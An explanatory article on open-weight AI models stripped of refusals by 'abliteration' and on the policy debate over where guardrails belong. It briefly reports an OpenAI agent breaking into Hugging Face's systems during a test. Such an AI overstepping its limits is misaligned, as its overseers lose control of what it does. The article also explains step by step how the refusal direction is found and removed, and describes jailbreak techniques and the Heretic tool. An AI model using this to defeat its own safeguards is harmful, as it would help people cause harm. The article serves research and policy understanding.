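# Open-weight AI models with their guardrails removed, and the debate over where guardrails belong

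## What open-weight models are and where a guardrail can sit

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Before publishing such a model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware. Anyone who has the parameters can undo this training, sometimes in minutes, and thousands of models altered in this way are in circulation. Engineers, companies and governments disagree about what to do about this. Some regard the model as only a tool and think guardrails belong in the systems around it. Others want to build guardrails into the parameters so deeply that they are hard to remove. Still others want developers to test each model for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release it.

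### Weights and training

Open-weight models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. A weight is a number that sets the strength of the connection between two units, and a large model has many billions of them. The weights encode what the model has learned, and they are stored in ordinary files that a person can copy.

Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries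 and international organisations. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but has no consistent way of responding to users.

Post-training shapes how the model responds. Developers show the model examples of good answers and reward the replies that human raters prefer. Refusal training is the part of this stage that teaches the model to decline certain requests. It adjusts the same weights that pre-training set but mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a model that declines a question about a toxin may still contain what it learned about toxins. Even after refusal training, models answer some harmful requests. They also refuse some harmless requests that look like harmful ones, an error known as over-refusal.

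Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chat app or an interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. In some cases customers may also train the model further on the developer's machines, but the weights stay with the developer. If the developer releases the weights, other people can adapt the model to their own needs. Bengio and colleagues mention minority languages and medical note-taking as examples. Users can also run the model on their own hardware, so they need not send sensitive data to anyone.

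"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", though people often use them interchangeably. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. This hardly matters for guardrails, since a person who wants to change a model's behaviour needs the weights but not information about the training data.

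### One request, two routes

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful output or being used for harm. Tracing a request, such as one for working malware, first through a hosted service and then through a downloaded copy shows where each guardrail sits.

In a hosted service, a request reaches the provider's servers through a user's account. An input filter, typically a separate and smaller model, classifies the text and can block it. If the text passes, it goes to the main model, which may refuse because of its training. If the model answers, an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The provider also monitors the account for signs of misuse across many conversations and can close it. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although filters use extra computing power and some attacks defeat them. Monitoring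 can also fail, because a user can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Developers differ widely in which of these layers they use.

Now the same person sends the same request to a copy of the model on a machine at home. There is no account, and the text goes straight to the weights without leaving the machine. The only guardrails left are refusal training and any gaps in the model's knowledge that the developer created by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. If the model refuses, the person can edit the weights to remove the refusal, and the developer will not find out.

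| Guardrail | Where it sits | In the hosted service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Provider's servers | Can check each request and answer | Absent, unless whoever runs the copy adds them |
| Account monitoring | Provider's servers | Can reveal patterns of misuse | Absent |
| Refusal training | Weights | Present | Present until someone edits it out |
| Missing knowledge | Weights | Present if the developer filtered the training data | Present until someone supplies the knowledge |
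| Updates and withdrawal | Provider's control of the service | Reach every user at once | Do not reach existing copies |

Model-level guardrails are in the weights, so every copy of the model includes them. Filters, monitoring, identity checks and limits on what a model may access are system-level guardrails, which stay on the provider's servers when someone downloads the weights. A site that hosts models can delete one, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep it and share it.

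### What people mean by "the system"

In standard usage, ChatGPT is a system and GPT-5 is a model inside it. But in arguments over open weights, "put the security in the system" can mean three different things, so people misunderstand one another.

One is the developer's hosted service, with the filters and monitoring just described.

A guardrail can also sit in the application that a business builds around a model. Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight model and turns it into an assistant for its customers. The bank can install its own filters, require a login, and keep the assistant away from the payment system. The Next Web, in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026), described one ready-made filter, Shieldstral, a small classifier from the French developer Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Business Standard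 noted in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (2026) that an organisation running a model in-house, like this bank, takes over responsibility for cybersecurity, updates and compliance.

People also use "guardrail" for downstream defences, which protect whoever might be attacked. Examples include email scanners that catch fraudulent messages, software patches that close holes before intruders find them, and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work the same way whether the attacker used an altered model, a closed one or no AI at all.

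Downloading a model's weights bypasses only the guardrails in the developer's hosted service. A bank's filters still guard its own assistant, and a scam email written by an altered model still has to get past the recipient's scanner. But the bank's filters apply only to people who use its assistant. A fraudster running a private copy of the model has no reason to install a filter against fraud, so the only remaining obstacles are any safeguards built into the weights and the target's own defenses.

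### Jailbreaks and altered models

One way to get an answer that a model was trained to withhold is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the training without changing the model's weights. People have posed requests as poems, put them in cipher, or translated them into languages that are rare in the training data. Jailbreaks work on both closed and open models. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A closed developer that learns of a jailbreak can patch its service for all users.

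An altered model is one whose weights someone has changed. Its refusals are gone for everyone who uses that copy, so users don't need specially worded prompts. One method is to retrain the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Another, now more common on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, is abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusal without that retraining. It finds and disables a "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times investigation carried by The Irish Times, describes how reporters used a tool named Heretic to do this to Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Abliteration requires access to the weights, so outsiders cannot easily use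 it on a closed model.

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report that WXXI News carried in May 2026, gives the fullest list of what people do with altered models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, named catching bad actors and cybersecurity research among the legitimate uses. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, added that police may use an altered model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Some users make pornography, and some people object to the refusals themselves. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate.

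The same account describes only a few harmful cases, but they are alarming. A participant in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, one user asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. Hunter worried less about the information than about the tone of some altered models, which responded to violent plans with cheerful encouragement that could push an isolated person closer to acting on them.

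The Financial Times and Alice tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 and found that it would answer a question about a chemical attack, write code to steal card details and produce stories describing child sexual abuse. The tests don't measure how often people make such requests. Altered models run on private machines, so nobody has a good way to count those requests, and the proportion of legitimate to harmful use is unknown.

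### How many altered models there are

Copies on public sites are easier to count. WXXI News reported about 600 abliterated models on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 6,000 by the end of May 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 for July, but that figure also includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic", so it doesn't show further growth between May and July. Hugging Face's content policy has become part of the dispute.

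Weidmann told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 "decensored" models since its release the year before, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times. Both figures come from him, and he has an interest in the tool's reputation. He also said he had removed the guardrails from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If that is typical, an altered version of a popular model exists from about the day the model is released.

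These figures don't measure how many people use altered models. One original can appear in many altered versions that differ only in size or format, and one person can download the same file repeatedly. The figures also leave out copies that people alter at home and never upload. They do show that a person who wants an altered model can get one without knowing how to make it.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

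Removing refusals does not make a model more capable, so the original's abilities set a rough ceiling on what an altered copy can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of that ceiling. For each major open-weight release, Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gaps may be longer, because closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

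Other measurements give a somewhat larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks models can complete. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months.

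The gap between open-weight and closed models matters most to defenders in cyberattack skills, where its size depends on the length of the task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest closed models from four months earlier. The lag was around seven months in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, as The Decoder reported in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026), though the institute considers this result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer scenarios. For most of 2025, the institute had put the cyber gap at six to ten months.

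Public benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One plausible explanation is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see. Three months is therefore probably a low estimate of the lag.

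The four-month gap also applies only to people with a great deal of hardware. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a Mozilla configuration that calls for 64 or more specialised chips to run it. The best open-weight models that fit on one server, or on a single chip, trail the closed leaders by more than four months. Someone running an altered model on a laptop is in effect well over four months behind, but a criminal group or government that can rent a data centre can avoid that extra lag.

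## How refusal is removed from a model's weights

Abliteration is the edit behind thousands of the altered models on public sites. Its name combines "ablation", the scientific term for removing a part to see what it did, and "obliteration", according to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Maxime Labonne, whose 2024 blog post made the technique popular, said in a comment on Hugging Face that the name came from a developer who goes by FailSpy. The method came out of basic research. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) set out to learn what happens inside a chat model when it declines a request.

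### The refusal direction

A model's activations are the numbers its layers pass to one another as it processes text. Each layer typically produces a few thousand of them for every word or word fragment. Activations depend on the text, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one request to the next.

A list of 4,000 numbers marks a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper. Earlier research had suggested that models represent many concepts, such as sentiment, humour and truth, as directions in this space. The further an activation reaches along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present. Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal.

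They ran a model on a set of harmful requests and averaged the activations, then did the same with harmless requests. Next they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, which gives an arrow pointing from harmless to harmful. Shrunk or stretched to a length of one, this arrow is the refusal direction, r. Finally, they took each activation x and removed the part of it that lay along r:

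x' = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x multiplies each number in r by the matching number in x and adds up the results. The sum measures how far x extends along r. Multiplying r by this sum gives the part of x that points in the refusal direction, and subtracting that part from x leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose a made-up model has only two numbers per activation, and harmful requests average (5, 6) while harmless ones average (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). If a new request produces the activation (4, 7), its component along r is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8, so the part to remove is 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4). That leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which has no component along r because 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

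The same operation moves both averages to the same point, (0.32, −0.24). The later layers can no longer use this difference to tell a typical harmful request from a typical harmless one, so they treat both as requests to answer.

Arditi and colleagues first removed refusal by changing the model's activations while it was running, then showed that a one-time change to the weights has exactly the same effect and makes it permanent.

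### Tests on 13 models

The team found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, before and after removing that direction. They checked the answers for stock phrases of refusal, such as apologies. They also used a separate model to classify whether each answer was harmful, because a damaged model might stop apologising but produce nonsense. The unaltered models refused nearly every request. After the removal, refusals fell and harmful answers rose across the 13 models.

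This shows only that refusal depends on the direction. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran the reverse test, adding the direction to the activations for 100 harmless requests. In the toy model, this would move a typical harmless request from (2, 2) to (5, 6), where the harmful ones lie. The real models began to refuse the harmless requests. One Gemma model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction stops refusal and adding it induces refusal, so the direction is a cause of the behaviour.

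The refusal direction also helps explain how some jailbreaks work. In these jailbreaks, an attacker adds a string of apparent gibberish, found by automated search, to the end of a request. When Arditi and colleagues added one such string to 128 harmful requests, a small Qwen model's activations along the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless requests. Random strings of the same length left the activations high. The gibberish therefore suppressed the refusal direction for the prompt it was attached to, as the weight edit does for every prompt, although the team examined only one such string on one model.

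On a second benchmark of 159 harmful requests, the edit's effectiveness varied, and it mattered whether the model ran with its default system prompt, a standing instruction that developers place before every conversation. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer from the edited models.

| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
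| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. Those guidelines may have restored some of the refusals that the edit had removed. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts does not explain the whole gap and that Llama-2 may respond more strongly to system prompts of any kind. Either way, the figures without the prompt are the relevant ones for a private copy, because whoever runs the copy decides whether to include a system prompt.

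### What the edit changes and what it leaves

Removing refusal leaves most of a model's other abilities intact. Arditi and colleagues compared edited and original models on standard tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics. After the edit, the largest Llama-3 model's general knowledge score went from 79.9% to 79.8%, and its mathematics score went from 91.2% to 90.8%. In 11 of the 13 models, all except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, no score changed by more than chance alone could explain.

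This fits earlier research on safety training. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews work on a model trained to be less toxic. The training left the ability to write toxic text in the weights and only taught the model to bypass it. If refusal training generally works this way, abliteration only removes the bypass.

Abliteration adds no facts or skills to a model, because it uses only the model's own activations. If a developer left dangerous material out of the training data, an abliterated copy still lacks it. It will attempt answers where the original would have declined, but those answers may be wrong, so the absence of refusals doesn't show how competent the copy is at harmful tasks.

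It is less clear whether an abliterated model still represents a request as harmful. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. Chat software wraps each request in formatting markers. Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether it was harmful, while activations at the markers after it clustered by whether the model would refuse. When the team left out those closing markers, a Llama-3 model's refusal rate on the same harmful requests dropped from 96% to 59%. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, concludes from this separation that a model may still represent a request as harmful even while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal.

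The same could hold after abliteration, but Arditi's method does not guarantee it. The method compares harmful requests with harmless ones. A chat model mostly refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones, so the direction the method finds may mix harmfulness with refusal. Arditi and colleagues say that the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

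The older way to remove refusal is to retrain the model on full answers to harmful requests, which it learns to imitate. Abliteration needs no such answers, and Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at under five dollars. Unlike abliteration, retraining can also teach the model facts and techniques it lacked, including those a developer deliberately left out. The effects of retraining are also harder to confine. Earlier studies that Arditi and colleagues cite found that even retraining on innocent material can weaken refusals, and other researchers have seen retraining on one narrow task produce bad behaviour in many unrelated areas.

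### One direction or several

The most criticized claim in the 2024 paper is the one in its title, that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions with an algorithm instead of averaging activations. The algorithm adjusted a direction step by step until removing it made a model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found "cones" of directions that pass this test. A cone consists of several directions at right angles to one another, up to five in these models, and every mixture of them in positive proportions.

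Directions at right angles might still be parts of one mechanism, since later layers can combine what earlier layers keep separate. Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting one direction weakened another at right angles to it in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if deleting either one left the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. Several directions met this standard, though each new one controlled refusal less well than those before it. In a small Gemma model, deleting more of the independent directions together produced more harmful answers, and deleting four produced more than deleting the single direction from Arditi's method. This suggests that the four were not all versions of the same thing, because deleting the second, third and fourth should then have added little.

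Piras and colleagues came to a similar view in *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025). When they removed several related directions from a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters, it gave harmful answers to 96% of requests, compared with 78% when they removed only one. They suggest that refusal occupies a curved region of the model's activation space, which a single straight line can only approximate.

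However, finding a new direction that works is weaker evidence for multiple refusal directions than it seems. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) describes a method that controls refusal by rotating activations, without estimating Arditi's direction. The activations end up far from that direction, but the paper does not conclude that one direction is insufficient, because each activation in the model contains 3,584 numbers, and two directions chosen independently in a space that large are almost always nearly perpendicular. This objection has little force against the independence test of Wollschläger and colleagues, which measures the effects of deleting directions and doesn't rely on the angle between them.

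Two studies from 2026 suggest that the number of directions a person must control depends on the kind of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports that for harmful requests, controlling more than one direction made no further difference. Different methods of calculation gave different directions, and several worked about equally well. A single direction was enough even when an instruction told the model to decline harmful requests, so the two newer models in the study lacked the protection that a system prompt gave Llama-2.

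Wang and colleagues then told the models to refuse every request, including a question about the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Removing the safety direction had little effect on these refusals. Removing five directions calculated specifically for them also failed. The Llama model refused almost as often, and the Qwen model's answers started to become incoherent.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, requests that lack necessary information, requests that treat the model as a human being, and harmless requests that a model wrongly declines. Most pairs of directions were roughly 50 to 65 degrees apart, so they were distinct but related. Yet adding any one of them made the models refuse almost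 everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. One direction produced remarks about not being human, another produced confusion about an incomplete question, and others produced warnings about illegality or harm.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar effect with two directions, one from cases where a model lacks the knowledge to answer and one from cases where the request is unsafe. Adding either direction tends to make a model refuse more, and the reason the model gives changes to match the direction added.

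The differences between directions mattered more when Joad and colleagues removed them. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds mostly disappeared, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in several other categories, such as those beyond their abilities. An abliterated model may therefore still reply that it can't open an attachment or that a question makes no sense. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories had a much larger effect, turning 70% to 87% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues attribute these results to a core of internal features that all the categories share, plus many smaller features that belong to one category or style.

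That averaged direction is still a single direction, so the two camps are partly answering different questions. One question is how a model represents refusal, and there is good evidence that the representation has more structure than a single direction. The other is how much a person has to remove to make refusals stop. Young points out that a representation with many dimensions does not prove that anyone must remove many. For harmful requests, removing one well-chosen direction stops most refusals, and removing more sometimes stops some of the rest.

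This conclusion has been tested on a limited range of model sizes. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but Wang and colleagues used models with 3 and 8 billion, and Joad and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, so refusal may have a more complex structure in models bigger than the ones they examined. Developers who want refusals to survive could protect one direction and still leave others open to attack.

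### Side effects

The one consistent drawback of abliteration in the original study was that all the edited models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of questions to which many people believe a false answer. In the largest model of each family, the score fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues noted that the questions deal with misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, subjects on which models often refuse, so removing refusal understandably affects the answers.

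Wollschläger and colleagues measured bigger losses when they applied the same method to newer models: 8.3 points for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and 7.5 for Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion. The directions from their own search reduced the loss by 40% on average. Some of the damage is therefore avoidable, because it comes from an imprecise estimate of the direction. Young likewise reports that some ways of making the edit reduce a model's abilities much more than others.

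The toy example shows how an edit aimed at harmful requests can affect harmless ones. The harmless average, (2, 2), also has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 along r, and the formula removes it too. If a real model uses the same direction for something else, such as caution, the edit changes that as well.

Arditi and colleagues saw no sign in preliminary experiments that the edit altered a model's personality beyond refusal. Aleksander Fafuła, an independent researcher in Poland, tested this at much greater length in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), using a task that gives a model nothing to refuse. He runs a simulated investment fund in which AI models discuss shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. For the study, he had a Gemma 4 model, a Qwen3 model and an abliterated version of each play the fund's research director and predict whether a share would rise or fall. Each model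 received identical briefings on 60 companies for each of 18 weeks and answered five times per case, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models. The two original models never refused, so any difference between an original and its altered version had to be a side effect of the edit.

Both altered models were more optimistic than the originals. The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. A rising market can't explain this, because both models in each pair received the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The altered models also used fewer words of doubt when they had to criticise their own decisions, with Qwen's rate falling from about 3.5 to 1.3 per hundred words. Stated confidence rose a lot in Qwen and fell very slightly in Gemma.

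The edit did not make the models better at investing. Over the 18 weeks, the altered Gemma's bets did better than the original's when the market rose and worse when it fell, as one would expect of a model that bets on rises more often. The edit also did not make the models generally careless. They followed the required format every time, and the two Qwen versions scored the same on Fafuła's other checks of instruction-following.

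The optimism result is the strongest part of the study because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. A second registered prediction, about very low confidence, failed because almost no answers in any version fell that low. The finding about words of doubt is exploratory because he finalized the word list only after the run. The study is a draft by one author and tested one task in one language. Both altered models came from the same maker, who has not fully published the procedure, so it's impossible to say whether a more careful edit would have had the same effects.

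Fafuła also had to discard one set of results because the altered Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. He repeated the whole run with the correct file. An earlier pilot was also flawed because the original and altered models had been compressed differently, and the pilot's main finding did not hold up in the clean test. An abliterated model downloaded from a public site may therefore have other changes besides the missing refusals, and comparing its answers with the original's won't by itself show which change caused a difference.

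## The case for putting security in systems and leaving the tool alone

Because anyone can edit out a model's refusals in minutes, some people want protection to come from the systems around the model and from downstream defences, and they regard the model itself as a general-purpose tool. Some make the moderate claim that defences against misuse should lie mainly outside the model, which leaves room for some refusal training. Others make the strong claim that building refusals into the weights is useless or even harmful. Their arguments concern context, responsibility, power and defence, and a person can accept one while rejecting the rest.

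### What a model cannot see

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument from context in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They say that whether an output does harm usually depends on who uses it and why, and that the model doesn't have this information.

Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. In small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. Suppose such an email tells an accountant that a project deadline is tonight and that she must open a link to approve a document. Honest colleagues send emails like this every day. This one is criminal because the link leads to a page that imitates a login screen and records her password. The attacker builds that page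 separately and gives the model only a request for a short, urgent email to an accountant.

A developer who wants the model to refuse this request has to base the refusal on something in it, but it contains nothing that an honest manager's request would not. Any rule that blocks the attacker's request would also block the manager's. Attackers would get around a rule against requests that mention phishing by leaving the word out. To block the email reliably, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails, and hardly anyone would want such a model.

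This problem is separate from jailbreaks and abliteration. The attacker in the example doesn't need to defeat a guardrail, because asking for an email breaks no rule. Making refusals impossible to remove from the weights would not stop him.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in disinformation. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could therefore ask a strictly truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. In biology, they argue, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about general laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain never to help one.

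Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences in systems that have information the model lacks. An email scanner can check where a link leads. A provider's analysts can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, perhaps after an attack has come to light, and learn far more about intent than the model can learn from a single request. But nobody can monitor a private copy this way, and they count monitoring as a potential safety advantage of closed models. Against an altered model on someone's own machine, their approach leaves only downstream defences, which they admit place a heavy burden on the rest of society.

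The best objection is that some outputs are harmful in any context. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this for AI-generated child sexual abuse material and say that training models to refuse such requests is important. They originally also made an exception for sexual images created without the subject's consent, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model can't detect whether the person consented. They still wrote that refusing to generate any nude images is a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, but that refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

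That correction weakens the argument more than they acknowledge. If a developer may refuse a whole category because its legitimate uses have little value, then a model's lack of context doesn't settle where guardrails belong. It only means that guardrails in the model will block more legitimate uses. That loss is prohibitive for emails, modest for nude images and close to nothing for child abuse material. Refusing dangerous biology may also block fewer legitimate uses than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because a developer could give up on certainty and refuse only the few most hazardous topics.

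Their exception also creates a difficulty for open-weight models. Only model-level guardrails could stop a model on a private machine from producing abuse material, and abliteration removes the model's refusals, as the Financial Times test of an altered Gemma 3 showed.

### Responsibility for use

Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, compared a language model to a hammer in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a July 2026 letter to his readers. He wrote that there is only so much anyone can do to make a hammer safe, and that whether it helps or harms depends more on responsible use than on how its maker built it. He would therefore put more effort into responsible use than into making models "safe". Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, made a similar argument to NPR, saying that a model is an information system like a search engine and that criminals use it because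 it is a tool.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that when governments restrict what AI companies can release, the burden falls on toolmakers instead of on the people who cause harm, and the public loses a useful tool because a few would misuse it. They compare this with a 1995 bill that followed the Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. They also mention the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

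These are precedents for resisting legal restrictions. They have little bearing on a developer who chooses to train refusal into its own model, because users can remove that training and so lose little freedom.

The analogy's main weakness is that a hammer does not supply expertise. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described a hacker who gave Anthropic's Claude vague, unskilled prompts and let it work out the rest. The model looked for exposed services and possible flaws, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. In such a case the model is more like a hired locksmith, and people expect locksmiths to turn down some jobs. A hammer also does not act on its own, as an OpenAI agent did when it broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. That break-in prompted Ng's letter.

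The hacking case weakens the analogy more than it supports guardrails. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed models with guardrails, and bypassed the guardrails by framing requests the right way. Lawfare judges that the same person could now automate as much with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally.

Ng accepts the comparison only in part. "Guardrails on LLMs do have a place," he wrote, and he wants models to refuse requests for detailed directions to hurt someone or for help with clearly criminal acts. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their 2024 essay that developers profit from the good uses of AI and so have a moral responsibility to bear some of the costs of the bad ones, although they knew of no legal way to make developers do so.

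### Who decides what people may ask

Weidmann's own case for removing refusals is more about power than about tools. *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026) quotes his description of Heretic as "fully automatic censorship removal". He objects that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable, and he worries about who will have models without such limits. A company that trains a model can always keep a version that never refuses and share it with whomever it likes. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". So he is working to keep Heretic available even if sites such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models.

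Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann make a more academic version of the argument in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend, which includes refusal training. They match current alignment techniques to actual and possible uses in censorship and manipulation. For example, a technique that teaches a model not to discuss explosives could also teach it not to discuss a massacre. In *The other side of AI safety*, an article from their university, LMU Munich, Hackemann said that authoritarian regimes already use AI to manipulate facts and shape public opinion.

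If Ball and Hackemann are right, the danger grows as guardrails become harder to remove. People can abliterate an open-weight model that a government has trained to avoid a subject, but not if the training resists tampering. The power argument therefore applies most strongly to closed services and tamper-resistant weights, and least to ordinary refusal training in an open-weight model, which anyone can undo.

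One objection is that giving everyone the same unrestricted model doesn't give everyone the same power, because governments and large companies can download it too and have far more computers to run it on. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, goes further in *AI #179 Part 2*. He argues that if very capable models circulate without working safeguards, and humans stay in control at all, governments will end up controlling people instead of models. This would mean some degree of mass surveillance at best and authoritarian rule at worst. He thinks not releasing such a model would leave everyone much freer.

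Weidmann and Mowshowitz both fear concentrated power, so their disagreement depends largely on how dangerous open-weight models will become. Governments will have little reason to police everyone who runs a model if the models remain comparable to search engines, but they seem very unlikely to do nothing if the models enable individuals to do what only states can do now. Mowshowitz admits that the capability level at which open weights become unsafe has turned out to be higher than he expected.

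### Equal tools for defenders

Joshua Saxe, until recently Meta's technical lead for AI security, gives the most detailed argument from defence. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (July 2026), he starts from the fact that attackers and defenders can use the same skill. A model that finds flaws in software helps intruders break in, but it also helps developers fix those flaws before release. The outcome depends on who adopts the skill faster and uses it better.

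Saxe thinks defenders have the advantage over attackers. There are far more of them, they have more computing power, and they control the software under attack. They also gain more from better tools, because skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, as companies discover when they pay testers to try. Attackers avoid closed models because the providers monitor use, and they can instead take an open-weight model only a few months behind, remove its refusals and train it further for attacks. Restrictions on closed models therefore fall mainly on defenders. Saxe concludes that closed developers should make their best cybersecurity abilities widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse.

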